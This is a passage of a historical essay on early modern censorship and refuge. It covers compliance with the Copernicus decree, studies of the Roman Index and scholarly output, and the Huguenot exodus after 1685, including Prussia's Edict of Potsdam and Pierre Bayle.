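Three powers wanted this man, each for its own purposes, and none of them was interested in freedom of thought. Galileo was less useful than he was to France, which was about to go to war with Spain, because Spain had not persecuted Galileo. Taking Galileo in would also have meant a direct quarrel with the pope, whom the French were courting.

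### How many owners corrected their Copernicus

Historians can tell unusually well whether anyone obeyed the 1616 decree. The Congregation wanted to keep Copernicus's book usable because the Church needed astronomy for its calendar, so in May 1620 it issued about a dozen precise changes. Most of them turned statements of fact into hypotheses. For example, a chapter heading "on the demonstration" of the earth's motion became "on the hypothesis" of it. The Vatican Observatory describes the changes as "just a few tweaks here and there".

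Owners had to make the changes by hand, so a surviving copy shows whether they did. Owen Gingerich, an astronomer and historian at Harvard, spent three decades tracking down copies of the first two editions. His census lists 277 copies from 1543 and 324 from 1566. He recorded the notes and corrections in each, and used marks of ownership to work out where most of them were in 1620.

Gingerich (1981), in *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus*, reported that owners or censors had corrected 33 of about 400 copies then in Europe. He found corrections in about 60 per cent of the copies in Italy, in few elsewhere, and in none in Spain or Portugal. The announcement of the finished census, which SpaceNews carried, gives the same figure for Italy and "virtually none" for the rest of Europe.

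The Italian percentage rests on a small number of books. Even if all 33 corrected copies had been in Italy, 60 per cent would imply only about 55 copies there in total. But the contrast with other countries is too large for this to matter much. There were exceptions, and PCPS-CE describes a Jesuit college's copy, now in Poznań, in which someone made every correction and noted on the title page that the book was therefore permitted.

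Protestant owners of Copernicus's book had no reason to follow Rome's instructions for censoring it, but coordination also failed among Catholic authorities that took censorship seriously. In France, many copies sat in Jesuit libraries, yet few were censored. Spain had its own inquisition and its own list of banned books. Juan de Pineda, the theologian who edited the Spanish list, cut a treatise by Copernicus's Protestant pupil Rheticus out of his own copy and left Copernicus's text alone. Spanish censors were looking for Protestant authors rather than for claims that the earth moves, which were Rome's concern.

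Even Italian compliance was sometimes nominal. Galileo crossed out the offending words in his own copy so lightly that he could still read them. Gingerich thinks the decree mostly gave Copernicus publicity. But the census can't measure how many people were afraid to write such a book, because it records only whether owners of an expensive technical book marked up their copies, which they could go on reading.

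### Descartes keeps *The World* in a drawer

By 1633, René Descartes had nearly finished *The World*, a treatise on physics in which the earth moves. He was living in the Dutch Republic, where the Inquisition could not reach him. Yet in a letter quoted in *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth* (Cabello, 2024), he wrote that Galileo's sentence had shaken him so much that he almost decided to burn his papers, or at least to let no one see them. He withheld the book, which appeared only in 1664, fourteen years after his death.

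Descartes was safe in the Dutch Republic and had printers there, so physical danger does not explain his decision to withhold *The World*. He was a Catholic who did not want to defy the Church, and he hoped that Jesuit colleges would teach his philosophy. The readers he most wanted lived under Rome's authority, which gave Rome some power over him even though it could not arrest him. In 1644 he published much of his physics in the *Principles of Philosophy*, with a definition of motion that let him deny, strictly speaking, that the earth moves. Rome still put his works on the Index in 1663.

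The five conditions describe what has to happen once an author tries to get an idea out, so they do not cover an author who decides not to try. We know about Descartes's case only because he was famous and kept up a large correspondence.

### Italian science after the trial

Gingerich also believes that the trial did far more damage than the corrections, but his claim that it "destroyed creative science in Italy for several generations" is too strong. Evangelista Torricelli succeeded Galileo as mathematician to the Grand Duke and described the first mercury barometer in 1644. From 1657 to 1667 two Medici brothers ran the Accademia del Cimento in Florence, one of Europe's earliest societies devoted to experiment. Marcello Malpighi, who worked mostly in Bologna, observed the capillaries in 1661 and later became the pope's physician.

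The Church itself paid for some of the best solar astronomy of the century. In 1655 Giovanni Domenico Cassini laid a long meridian line on the floor of the basilica of San Petronio in Bologna, a city in the Papal States. He used the sun's image on the line to measure how the sun's apparent size changed through the year. His results supported part of Kepler's theory, and he could report them safely because the geometry is the same whether the earth or the sun moves.

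The Accademia del Cimento published experiments on heat, air pressure and freezing, and avoided the subject of the earth's motion. One of its members, Giovanni Borelli, proposed a mechanical account of planetary orbits in a book ostensibly about Jupiter's moons. Italians went on doing good science, but they had a strong reason to stay away from the question on which Galileo had been condemned. The condemnation probably influenced their choice of subjects more than their decision to do science at all.

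### Did the condemnation move science north?

Some Copernican science had been northern from the start. Presses north of the Alps printed both early editions of *De revolutionibus*, and Gingerich describes Kepler's book of 1597, written while he taught in Austria, as the first openly heliocentric treatise since Copernicus. The lead Italy could lose was in telescopic astronomy and mechanics.

Cabello has made the most extensive attempt to measure the change. He uses biographies in Wikidata, an online database, to count notable scientists per head in each city. Catholic and Protestant cities followed similar trends until about 1550, when the Catholic ones began to fall behind. By the seventeenth century, Catholic-ruled cities had about 45 per cent fewer scientists per head than if they had kept pace (a gap of 59 log points). Within Italy, cities with an inquisitorial tribunal did about 30 per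 cent worse than comparable cities without one.

Galileo's trial cannot have been the original cause, since the gap opened some eighty years earlier. In Spain the break came just after 1558, when the discovery of secret Protestant groups led the crown to ban study abroad and to threaten death for owning forbidden books. Cabello blames the whole Catholic campaign against Protestantism, in which Galileo's trial was a late and rather unusual episode. The trial may have worsened the decline, since the drop among the most famous researchers in Italy, Iberia and Belgium was steepest after the early 1630s.

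The counts include only people famous enough to have an online biography, and "scientist" includes philosophers, historians and astrologers. Cabello acknowledges that most historians of science now reject the view he defends. But a general bias against Catholics in the sources would not explain why some Italian cities did worse than their Catholic neighbours.

The move of trade to the Atlantic is an obvious rival explanation, but Cabello still finds the gap after controlling for each city's distance from the ocean. He also compares the two halves of the Dutch-speaking Low Countries, which had much in common until Spain reconquered the south in the 1580s. Science then declined in the south, even during the truce of 1609–21, when its economy was recovering. However, the Dutch also blocked Antwerp's access to the sea and many educated families moved north, which weakens the comparison. Cabello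 finds that the migration of scientists explains little, but he would miss scientists whose parents had migrated. Isaac Beeckman, who introduced the young Descartes to mathematical physics, would count as a northern scientist because he was born in the Dutch town of Middelburg, although his family had fled the Spanish south.

War and plague are also poor explanations, at least on Cabello's evidence. He finds no visible drop in intellectual activity from the devastation of the Thirty Years War or the Italian Wars. Patronage matters more in individual lives. Cassini left Bologna for Paris in 1669 because Louis XIV offered him an observatory and a large salary. He moved from one Catholic ruler to another, so his departure is better evidence for the influence of French money than for that of the Inquisition.

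The explanation based on universities comes from de la Croix and Morault's *Winners and Losers from the Protestant Reformation*, which counts two universities as linked if the same scholar taught at both. On the eve of the Reformation, 27.5 per cent of links were between a university that would stay Catholic and one that would turn Protestant. The share of links between Catholic and Protestant universities was 6 per cent from 1598 to 1684. Well-connected universities published more, so losing these links probably hurt the ones that became isolated.

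| Period | Publications, old Catholic universities | Publications, old Protestant universities | Sciences' share of all Catholic publications | Sciences' share of all Protestant publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1523–1597 | 14,183 | 8,084 | 9% | 8% |
| 1598–1684 | 10,329 | 12,310 | 14% | 10% |
| 1685–1793 | 14,184 | 19,767 | 21% | 13% |

Catholic scholars as a group did not turn away from science, which grew faster as a share of their output than of Protestants' output. But the total output of the old Catholic universities, those founded before 1523, fell in the seventeenth century, while that of the old Protestant universities rose. Treating religious division as a cause of this decline is awkward for the fragmentation thesis. Division gave banned authors somewhere to publish, but it also stopped professors from moving between Padua and Leipzig.

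Sticker's preprint *Activation and Alignment* (2026) makes the outcome more accidental. He argues that the Scientific Revolution needed investigators who found an unsolved puzzle intolerable, and institutions that turned their obsession into a lasting tradition. He thinks these came together around Padua and Venice and around Oxford and London, through self-governing universities, competitive appointments and state patronage. Padua and Venice were Catholic, so religion cannot be the full explanation. However, Sticker infers the investigators' obsession from how hard they worked, which makes that part of his theory difficult to test.

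Copernican science probably did not simply move north after Galileo's condemnation. Cabello finds that growth slowed across Europe as a whole, whereas it should have sped up in northern Europe if the north had simply gained the talent that Italy lost. *Science under Inquisition* estimates that the Roman Inquisition reduced scientific scholarship in Italy by about 24 per cent and also harmed science in the rest of Europe. Havens saved particular books and people but did not make up for what the Inquisition prevented.

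Cabello's results do support the part of the thesis about coordination. In his account, Protestants were no more tolerant than Catholics, and cities under full Calvinist control also declined. Protestant cities with a sizeable Catholic minority did better than others. He doubts that diversity itself produced the ideas, because tolerant Poland did not become a scientific power. He suggests instead that a mixed population made an orthodoxy harder to enforce. In preliminary work, *Divided into progress!* (2026), Cabello also finds that cities surrounded by many states suffered less creative decline during religious conflict.

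Italy had many states too, but Spain ruled Milan, Naples and Sicily, and the Roman Inquisition had tribunals in most of the rest of northern and central Italy. An author who moved from Tuscany to the Papal States would have a new ruler but still be subject to the Inquisition.

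## The Roman Index and what printing records show

The inquisitor who had orders to stop Galileo's last book in Venice had no authority in Leiden, so it was published there. One book is little evidence about censorship in general, but economists have studied hundreds of thousands of editions to find out what happened to authors after Catholic authorities banned them. They identify the bans from the Roman Index, the Catholic Church's list of forbidden books and authors, and from its local editions.

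### One list in theory, many in practice

The earliest lists were local. The University of Paris issued the first formal index in 1544. The University of Louvain, in the Low Countries, followed in 1546, the Portuguese Inquisition in 1547, Venice in 1549 and the Spanish Inquisition in 1551. Pope Paul IV published the first Roman list only in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion and were banned because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers objected, and in 1564 a papal commission replaced the list with a revised version, the Tridentine Index. One part named authors and banned all their works, past and future. Another listed single books by authors who still belonged to the Church, and a third covered anonymous works.

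Rome held that the Index bound Catholics everywhere, whether or not their rulers accepted it. The rulers disagreed, as Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) explain in *Freedom of the Press?*. Portugal, Bavaria and the territory of modern Belgium adopted the Index by edict, while France and most of Germany did not. Spain adopted Rome's general rules for judging books but never treated a Roman list as binding.

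Enforcement depended on local officials. In Venice they searched the customs house, shops and storerooms, fined booksellers and burned what they found. Elsewhere censors used the place of printing as a shortcut. In 1582 the bishop of Vienna advised letting in books from Munich, Ingolstadt and Cologne and forbidding those from Wittenberg and Tübingen. Not Even Past describes surviving Italian copies of scientific books in which the names of two Protestant naturalists, Conrad Gesner and Leonhart Fuchs, are disguised in ink.

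Protestants found the censors' lists useful in places where the censors had no power. Librarians in Oxford used the Index as a guide to the best Protestant scholarship, according to The New York Review of Books. The University of Notre Dame records that in 1601 the press of Thomas Portau in Saumur, a French Protestant town, reprinted an official list of passages to cut, with an essay pointing out how harmless some of those passages were.

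### Authors before and after a ban

Becker and colleagues identified 2,118 authors on the sixteenth-century lists and looked for them in the Universal Short Title Catalogue, which aims to record every known book printed in Europe up to 1650. The catalogue contains 709,986 editions, and 95,939 of them (13.5 per cent) were by authors whom some Catholic authority listed, though many of these editions came out before the ban.

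An author's popularity can fade without censorship, so the study compared listed authors with unlisted ones. For each local index, it recorded whether each city within 500 kilometres printed each author in each of the three decades before and after the ban. If the two groups' popularity followed the same trend before the ban, any extra fall among the listed authors afterwards measures the ban's effect. The earlier trends did match, except before the Roman list of 1559, when the authors about to be banned were slightly more popular.

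In any decade before 1544, a city near Paris had a 2.3 per cent chance of printing a given author whom the Paris index would soon list. The index lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two thirds. The table gives the equivalent figures for six lists and splits the fall between cities inside and outside the territory of the government behind each one.

| Index | Chance before the ban | Change after it (points) | Inside the territory | Outside it |
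|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Louvain 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Venice 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Rome 1559 | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Parma 1580 | 1.1% | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Munich 1582 | 1.3% | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Munich's overall figure is not statistically significant, and neither are the figures for cities outside the territories of Rome and Munich. An Antwerp list of 1569 had no clear effect over the full three decades. Estimates of how many editions a city printed are less precise throughout than estimates of whether it printed an author at all.

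Distance also mattered, though less clearly. The chance fell by 2.3 points within 250 kilometres of each of Paris, Louvain and Venice, and by 1.3, 0.7 and 0.9 points respectively between 250 and 500 kilometres away. Most of these differences between near and far places are not statistically significant.

Becker and colleagues conclude that an index worked only in the jurisdiction that issued it, but their own figures show that printing also declined outside the territory for the Paris, Louvain, Venice and Parma indexes. One plausible reason is that the neighbours were issuing their own lists. The circle around Paris includes the Low Countries, where Louvain published its index two years later. If the two lists named many of the same people, part of the decline across the border was due to correlated suppression, meaning that several powers suppressed the same authors at once. The study can't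 separate this from the effect of the Paris list outside its own territory.

Some printers may also have complied because they agreed with the censors, and a nearby border would have made no difference to them. Becker and colleagues used the number of municipalities named after saints around each printing city as a rough measure of local piety. Around Paris, the chance of printing a listed author fell by 2.0 percentage points in the more pious half of cities and by 0.9 in the rest. Around Louvain, the figures were 1.8 and 0.2.

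Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) write in *The unintended consequences of censorship*, a summary for general readers, that the Church seems to have succeeded in its main aim of quelling dissent. That is fair for places where Catholic authorities could enforce a list, but the banned works did not necessarily disappear from Europe. The comparison for the Paris index leaves out printers in Wittenberg, which lies well outside the circle around Paris. Within the Holy Roman Empire, listed authors' share of all editions fell sharply in Catholic cities after about 1550. In Protestant cities, where it had been around 60 per cent for decades, it declined more gradually. After 1564, the average edition of Luther was printed about 75 kilometres farther north than before. According to an older history that Becker and colleagues cite, the Paris bans moved business to Lyon and increased printing in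 Holland.

Printing records also can't show what people read. *Beyond Sarpi* (2026) examines how Italians read prohibited books about the Council of Trent, in the country where Rome's censors were strongest.

The later Italian lists worked mainly against Catholics. After the Rome and Parma indexes, listed Protestants were no less likely to be printed than unlisted Protestants, while other listed authors became less likely to be printed. There was little Protestant printing near Rome left to suppress. Even before the ban, a Protestant who would soon be listed had only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a printer there in a given city and decade. Becker and colleagues suggest that the Church failed to undo the Reformation but kept its own dissenters from starting another.

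### Did defiant cities attract talent?

Cities that kept printing banned authors also attracted more notable people, though this finding covers only the Holy Roman Empire. Becker and colleagues took 3,670 people with known places of birth and death from a German biographical dictionary and treated the place of death as the last place of work. A hundred extra books of any kind in a decade was associated with about 0.10 more notable immigrants to a city. If the books were by banned authors, the increase was larger by another 0.12, although this addition is only weakly significant.

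The pattern appears in Catholic cities, where a hundred extra listed books over a fifty-year period were associated with a net gain of about 0.33 notable people. There was no such link in Protestant cities, presumably because printing a banned author there was not an act of defiance.

The comparison accounts for permanent differences between cities but not for changes within them. A town that expanded its university would hire scholars and print more controversial books, whatever its attitude to Rome. The scholars might also have brought the books with them. These results are consistent with the idea that thinkers preferred freer cities, but they don't establish it.

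Becker and colleagues also report that defiant cities grew faster. In their estimates, a typical increase in the share of banned books was associated with a population about 7.5 per cent larger in 1600. However, their printed formula for defiance subtracts the later share of banned books from the earlier one, so a positive value would mean that a city had become more compliant. This may be only a misprint, but the paper's July 2026 listing still showed only working-paper versions, and the growth result is best left aside until the formula is clarified in a final version.

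### How censorship redirected Italian scholars

A count of banned authors misses scholars who chose safe subjects and were never censored. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) try to account for these scholars.

Blasutto and de la Croix collected 2,944 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted their publications in modern library catalogues and checked their names against the Index. The median Italian scholar of 1470–1539 had 93 publications, compared with 27 for 1680–1749. For Europe as a whole, the figures were 53 and 51. The share of Italian scholars with a banned work fell from 11 to 5 per cent. Banned authors had far more publications than the rest, but this gap narrowed. Blasutto and de la Croix note that the best scholars may have turned to safer work, or the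 Church may have changed its targets, or both. The counts include editions published after an author's death, so they measure later fame as well as output.

To go further they built a model. Each generation learns from the books it can get, keeps the best ideas and adds new ones. Every author then has two possible books, one that complies with Church teaching and one that does not, and a printer publishes whichever is worth more. Let m be the non-conformist share in one generation, and β the fraction of non-conformist books that the Church makes unavailable. The share in the next generation is then

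(1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²].

The squares arise because a large share both reflects that non-conformist books are already good and makes them easier for the next generation to find. Whichever kind of book is ahead therefore tends to pull further ahead. Without censorship, the tipping point is 50 per cent. At the estimated β of 18 per cent, it rises to about 55 per cent. The estimated non-conformist share in 1470–1539 was 52 per cent, between the two, so fairly light censorship turned a rise into a decline. In the simulation, the share falls to 29 per cent by 1680–1749 with censorship and rises to 62 per cent without it.

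Only the scholars, their publications and the bans come directly from the records. Blasutto and de la Croix estimated the censorship rate and five other quantities by finding the values that best reproduced those records. The non-conformist shares are outputs of the model, because nobody can count the writers whose work would have offended Rome if its censors had noticed it. The uncensored Italy is a simulation. The result also depends on the starting share. If the true share had been 49 or 56 per cent, the same censorship would have changed the speed of the trend but not its direction.

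They estimate that, without censorship, average log publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher in 1680–1749, or between 27 and 59 per cent higher under alternative assumptions and samples. In the simulation the log average rises from 4.2 to 6.0, which means roughly six times as many publications for a typical scholar. By comparison, if Italian incomes had not fallen, the log average would have been 12 per cent higher.

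About half the loss comes from books that readers could no longer get, which left later authors with less to build on. The other half comes from talent moving into compliant work, where the model's estimates of quality are lower. Because the two effects overlap, Blasutto and de la Croix divide the overlap proportionally. They cite Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who left the field and became an authority on canon law, as an example of someone changing subject, but they offer no evidence that he did so out of fear of the censors.

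In an earlier draft, Blasutto and de la Croix (2022) estimated that the censorship rate was 19 per cent, that the non-conformist share fell from 51 to 24 per cent, and that censorship reduced log publications by 34 per cent. The 34 per cent is a loss from the uncensored level, while the published 43 per cent is a gain from the censored level. That gain is equivalent to a loss of about 30 per cent, slightly less than in the draft.

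As a check, the model was also run for Great Britain, with no censorship and a lower starting level of knowledge, and it followed the British figures fairly closely. This makes the model more credible, but Britain differed from Italy in many other ways.

Blasutto and de la Croix also say that Italy's division limited how harshly the Church could censor, because an offended Italian state might have started protecting heretical authors and publishers. They offer this as an explanation and do not test it. If they are right, a single Italian state might have allowed harsher censorship. Suppose it had let the Church remove 40 per cent of non-conformist books, a figure chosen only for illustration. Under the formula, the non-conformist share would have dropped from 52 per cent to about 5 per cent over the same three periods, instead of to 29 per cent.

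### Spain, where Crown and Church acted together

Spain came closer to that kind of control. The Inquisition began there in 1478 at the monarchy's request, and a law of 1502 required a permit to print or import books. Castile and Aragon kept separate laws and parliaments, but the Inquisition had authority in both, so an author gained little by moving from one to the other.

Becker and colleagues find effects close to zero for the Spanish index of 1551. Even before the index, a Spanish city had only a 0.2 per cent chance of printing a given soon-to-be-listed author in a given decade, less than a tenth of the figure around Paris. Spanish printers almost never published the ten leading Protestant authors. Becker and colleagues think the Inquisition had already suppressed such printing, and add that expensive paper and a small printing industry also discouraged publishers. A before-and-after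 comparison shows little change where suppression was already thorough, so the small Spanish effect does not indicate that Spanish censorship was weak.

Scholarly output in Spain and Portugal also fell further than in Italy. Blasutto and de la Croix report that the median number of publications per scholar there dropped from 47 in 1470–1539 to 6 in 1680–1749. They did not model Spain, so they do not estimate how much of this drop censorship caused.

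*The Long-Run Effects of Religious Persecution* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) compares municipalities using records of the Spanish Inquisition's trials. Places where the Inquisition was more active are poorer today, with less education and lower trust between people. This is evidence of lasting harm, but many of the trials had nothing to do with books, and the study does not measure whether banned ideas survived.

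Even Spain had foreign presses within reach. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* exhibition uses a popular Spanish prayer book, banned at Valladolid, to illustrate how forbidden works went underground or were published beyond the censors' reach. All of these studies cover censors who did not control neighbouring states. They are good evidence that bans reduced printing where authorities enforced them, and weaker evidence that the effect faded across borders. They cannot measure how much more a single censor for all of Europe would have suppressed.

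## The Huguenots' flight from France after 1685

Records of banned books leave out most victims of religious persecution, because most never published anything. In France after 1685, these victims were Huguenots, or French Protestants, and they numbered in the hundreds of thousands. Historians know roughly how many escaped abroad and how many stayed.

### From toleration to a closed border

Henry IV issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598 to end the French wars of religion. It let Protestants worship in public alongside the Catholic majority, at a time when most European states allowed only one form of worship. Unlike the Peace of Augsburg, it kept both faiths under one ruler, so French Protestants' freedom depended on a single government upholding the edict.

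Henry's grandson Louis XIV wanted to reduce the number of Protestants gradually. *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* (Van der Linden, 2022) quotes the king's memoirs, in which he planned to grant them nothing new and to confine their existing rights within "the narrowest limits that justice and propriety would permit". From 1681 royal officials in several provinces used a harsher method, the *dragonnades*, billeting soldiers in Protestant homes until the family converted. In Languedoc, pastors held services on the ruins of demolished churches and some communities armed themselves. Royal troops killed about 4,000 Protestants there in the autumn of 1683.

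Peace abroad gave Louis the chance to go further. He had been at war for much of his reign and did not want to fight at home as well, but he made peace with the Dutch in 1678 and a truce with Spain and the Empire in 1684. Charles V had attacked the German Protestants in 1546 after a similar pause in his foreign wars. Competition for prestige gave Louis another reason to persecute. He was quarrelling with Pope Innocent XI over the appointment of bishops, and he had damaged his standing among Catholics by ignoring the pope's appeal for troops when the Ottomans besieged Vienna in 1683. Van der Linden thinks the revocation was partly an attempt to repair that reputation, although he puts more weight on the bitter memories of the civil wars that Catholics and Protestants had each passed down. Innocent celebrated the revocation with a special mass but still refused to install Louis's bishops.

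Louis revoked the edict at Fontainebleau in October 1685. The Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* gives his terms in English. He ordered the demolition of every Protestant church, banned Protestant worship even in private houses, and required parents to have newborns baptised by a Catholic priest or pay a fine of at least 500 livres. Pastors, who might have preached resistance, had a fortnight to convert or leave the country. Other Protestants were forbidden to leave. Men who tried faced the galleys, and women faced prison and confiscation of property. Louis had first banned Protestant emigration in 1669, according to the Musée protestant's *The Huguenot Refuge*.

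This was harsher than the rule at Augsburg, which had at least let Catholics and Lutherans leave. The last article of Louis's edict did promise that Protestants could live and trade undisturbed if they held no services. Van der Linden thinks Louis probably included it to placate foreign Protestant rulers who had protested against the *dragonnades*. But the promise protected no one. Louis's war minister, Louvois, told the royal official in Normandy to billet more soldiers on anyone stubborn enough to rely on it.

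### How many left, and why most did not

Van der Linden estimates that 150,000 of France's 730,000 Protestants had escaped by 1700. *Background of the Huguenot Migration* estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 left, out of about 900,000. The Musée protestant counts 180,000 departures between 1680 and 1715, and Banks (2026), in *Inventing the Refugee Crisis*, gives around 200,000. Depending on which figures one combines, between a sixth and just over a quarter of French Protestants left, and more than half a million stayed.

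Most of the refugees went to Switzerland, England, the Dutch Republic and the German states. Smaller groups reached colonial America and South Africa.

Leaving was dangerous. In Normandy, eight navy ships and extra guards patrolled the coast, and officials searched for stowaways on every ship going down the Seine from Rouen to Le Havre. Anyone who got through would probably arrive poor, since the edict also forbade Protestants to take their goods out of the country. Many refugees lived on charity or badly paid work. Louis repeatedly offered to restore the property of those who came back, and some accepted.

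Families that stayed could sign a statement of conversion and attend mass but keep their faith, praying as Protestants at home. For a household with a farm and small children, this must often have looked safer than attempting a night crossing and risking the galleys if caught.

The people who reached Prussia give some idea of who was able to leave. *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung 2014) cites an estimate that 45 per cent of them were small artisans and craftsmen and 20 per cent were workers and apprentices. Only 15 per cent were farmers, though most Europeans then lived off the land. Leaving was harder for a farmer, who had to abandon his land, than for a weaver, who could take his skill with him. But the figures also reflect whom Prussia would accept, because in February 1686 its ruler began to turn away unskilled Huguenots.

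### What Prussia offered and what it gained

That ruler was Frederick William, Elector of Brandenburg and grandfather of the king who later took in the Salzburg Lutherans. He answered Louis three weeks after the revocation with the Edict of Potsdam, dated 29 October in the old calendar still used in Brandenburg. He was a Calvinist, although most of his subjects were Lutherans, and he wrote of his sympathy for the Huguenots, who shared his faith. He also needed people, because the Thirty Years War and the plague had emptied many of his towns. He wanted taxpayers, soldiers, and craftsmen who could make goods that his subjects were buying from abroad.

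His terms, translated in German History Intersections' *The Edict of Potsdam (October 29, 1685)*, dealt with most of the practical obstacles to settling in a new country:

- Agents in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Cologne would provide ships or boats for the journey, and those on the Rhine route also money and passports.
- Refugees could have abandoned houses for nothing, with free timber and lime for repairs, and the state would compensate the former owners.
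- They would pay no tax except the ordinary excise for six years in a repaired house, or ten years in a new one.
- Towns would admit them to citizenship and the crafts without a fee, and anyone who wanted to manufacture cloth or hats would get help with money.
- Each town's refugees would have their own pastor and services in French.

Frederick William's offer was for fellow Calvinists and did not commit him to tolerating anyone else. Catholics were told not to expect the same favour.

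Between 16,000 and 20,000 Huguenots came, to a country of about 1.5 million people. More than 5,000 of them settled in and around Berlin, where they made up as much as a fifth of the population. Prussian rulers later boasted of the results, so the accounts written for them are unreliable. Hornung tried to measure the gain independently. He combined lists of the refugees living in each town in 1700 with a survey of Prussia's textile manufactories in 1802, which recorded their workers, looms, materials and output. He then estimated an equation of this form:

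ln(output) = a + b₁ ln(workers) + b₂ ln(looms) + b₃ ln(materials) + φ × (Huguenot share of the town) + other controls.

Across 693 manufactories, Hornung estimates that each additional percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population in 1700 went with about 1.5 per cent more output from the same inputs in 1802 (φ = 1.46). Huguenots averaged 5.8 per cent of the population in towns that took any, which implies a gain of roughly 9 per cent.

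The refugees may have settled in towns that were going to prosper anyway. Hornung therefore uses each town's population loss in the Thirty Years War as an instrument for its Huguenot share, because officials steered refugees towards depopulated towns and the plague seems to have struck rich and poor towns alike. In the 71 towns with the fullest data, this gives a coefficient of 1.67, close to the 1.59 from a simple comparison of the same towns. However, wartime losses predict the Huguenot share only weakly. The usual test statistic is 5.7, below the minimum of 10 that economists generally want. It rises to 15.4 when he uses the number of refugees in textile trades instead of the Huguenot share of the population.

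The Edict of Potsdam also gives reason to doubt that the refugees were placed at random. It let them settle wherever they liked and recommended nine towns as cheap places to live and convenient for trade. Hornung argues that if the placement was not random, his results show what skilled immigrants add to a town with unused economic potential. He also finds no significant effect across 694 manufactories outside textiles, which should have done better too if the refugees' towns were simply more promising. This makes it more likely that the refugees' skills mattered, although the exact size of the gain remains uncertain.

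The gain, whatever its size, came slowly. Many of the early Huguenot manufactories made luxury goods that few Prussians could afford, and they closed when the subsidies ran out. Of the 402 textile manufactories on a 1769 list whose founding dates are known, only one was founded before 1700. Hornung thinks the refugees' knowledge survived because they trained local apprentices, as many of their contracts with the state required. Frederick William admitted the Huguenots for the benefits he expected, but he died in 1688, before most of those benefits came. His expectation was enough to meet the third condition, which requires only that a host believe refugees will be useful.

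France seems to have lost less from the Huguenots' flight than Prussia hoped to gain. Van der Linden reports that Catholics quickly took over the trades that Protestants had dominated, and that war and taxation cost the French crown far more than the exodus did. This counts against the claim that competition between states protected dissent, because Louis's losses were too small to make him relent. Competition for talent also depends on people being able to leave, and Louis could guard the border when they threatened to go.

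### Pierre Bayle in Rotterdam

Pierre Bayle left France four years before the revocation. He was a pastor's son who had converted to Catholicism as a student and then returned to Protestantism, which made him a relapsed heretic in French law. He taught philosophy at the Protestant academy in Sedan until the crown closed it in 1681. He then found a salaried post in Rotterdam, where he could publish in French through Dutch printers who supplied readers abroad.

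From there he published the attack on a Catholic history of Calvinism that the hangman burned in Paris. In 1684 he started the *Nouvelles de la République des Lettres*, a monthly journal that reviewed new books for scholars across Europe, and he edited it until exhaustion forced him to stop in 1687. French officials arrested his brother Jacob, a pastor in the south, in the summer of 1685. Jacob died in prison in Bordeaux that November, a few weeks after Louis gave pastors two weeks to leave the kingdom.

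Bayle responded to the persecution with the *Philosophical Commentary* of 1686, an argument against forcing anyone's conscience. Catholic preachers had justified the *dragonnades* with the line "compel them to come in" from Luke's gospel. Bayle argued that no reading of scripture could be right if it commanded a crime, and that a person who sincerely holds a mistaken belief is still bound to follow it. He extended toleration to Jews, Muslims and others whom most Protestants would have excluded. Even in the Dutch Republic, he published the book under a false name and falsely gave Canterbury as the place of publication.

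Bayle had reason to be careful, because many of his fellow refugees did not want toleration of that kind. Pierre Jurieu, a theologian who had been his colleague in both Sedan and Rotterdam, thought that rulers should suppress false religion and objected only when they suppressed his own. Jurieu also hoped that William III, the Dutch stadtholder who had become king of England, would defeat Louis and restore Protestant worship in France, while Bayle urged the exiles to stay loyal to the French crown. Jurieu accused Bayle of atheism and of writing an anonymous pamphlet that mocked the refugees, and in 1693 Rotterdam's city council took away Bayle's chair and salary.

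Bayle stayed in Rotterdam and went on writing. His *Historical and Critical Dictionary*, first published in 1697, buried sceptical arguments in long footnotes to the lives of famous people. The refugees' church summoned him to answer complaints that it was obscene and too kind to atheists. Bayle agreed to cut the worst passages from the next edition, but according to Mokyr, so many customers protested that the publisher printed the original text as an appendix. Bayle's critics could get him dismissed and make him revise his book, but they could not keep the original from readers willing to pay for it. In Rotterdam he was safe and had a press, but he still had to answer to other people's orthodoxy, and the city could not protect his brother.

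### A century without legal worship

The exiles' writing reached France quickly. With their pastors gone, Protestants met in secret to sing psalms and read out printed sermons, many written by pastors abroad and smuggled in. Lay preachers later led these meetings, and some refugee ministers slipped back across the border to baptise children and perform marriages. The secret churches were strongest in the southern mountains, where the king's officials had only patchy control, so weak enforcement at home protected many of those who stayed.

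Foreign armies helped much less. Refugees lobbied William III, and the revocation strengthened the mostly Protestant alliance that fought Louis from 1688 or 1689 until 1697. In the peace treaty, Louis recognised William as king of England but did not restore Protestant worship in France. In the Cévennes mountains, young Protestants who had never seen a Huguenot church fought the royal army in the Camisard revolt, which lasted until 1710. The revolt failed, but the secret churches continued after it ended.

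Arguments for toleration took much longer to affect the law. The French government banned Bayle's *Dictionary*, yet the literary historian Daniel Mornet found it in more than half of 500 private library catalogues from 1750 to 1780. Voltaire, who admired Bayle, took up the case of Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant whom the authorities in Toulouse executed in 1762 for a murder he almost certainly did not commit. His campaign embarrassed the courts and made the treatment of Protestants a public scandal. Bayle plausibly influenced this campaign, but it would be hard to show how much. The crown also had a practical problem, since the law did not recognise the marriages of hundreds of thousands of its subjects, and their children could not safely inherit.

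The exiles and their books did well by the five conditions. Several rulers refused to follow Louis, had their own reasons to admit his subjects and could usually resist him. The fourth condition failed, however, in Mannheim, a German town where many Huguenots had settled. French troops captured it in 1689, and the whole colony had to flee again, to Magdeburg in Frederick William's old lands. For those who stayed in France, the second condition had already failed at the border, so the number of tolerant rulers beyond it made little difference to where they could worship.

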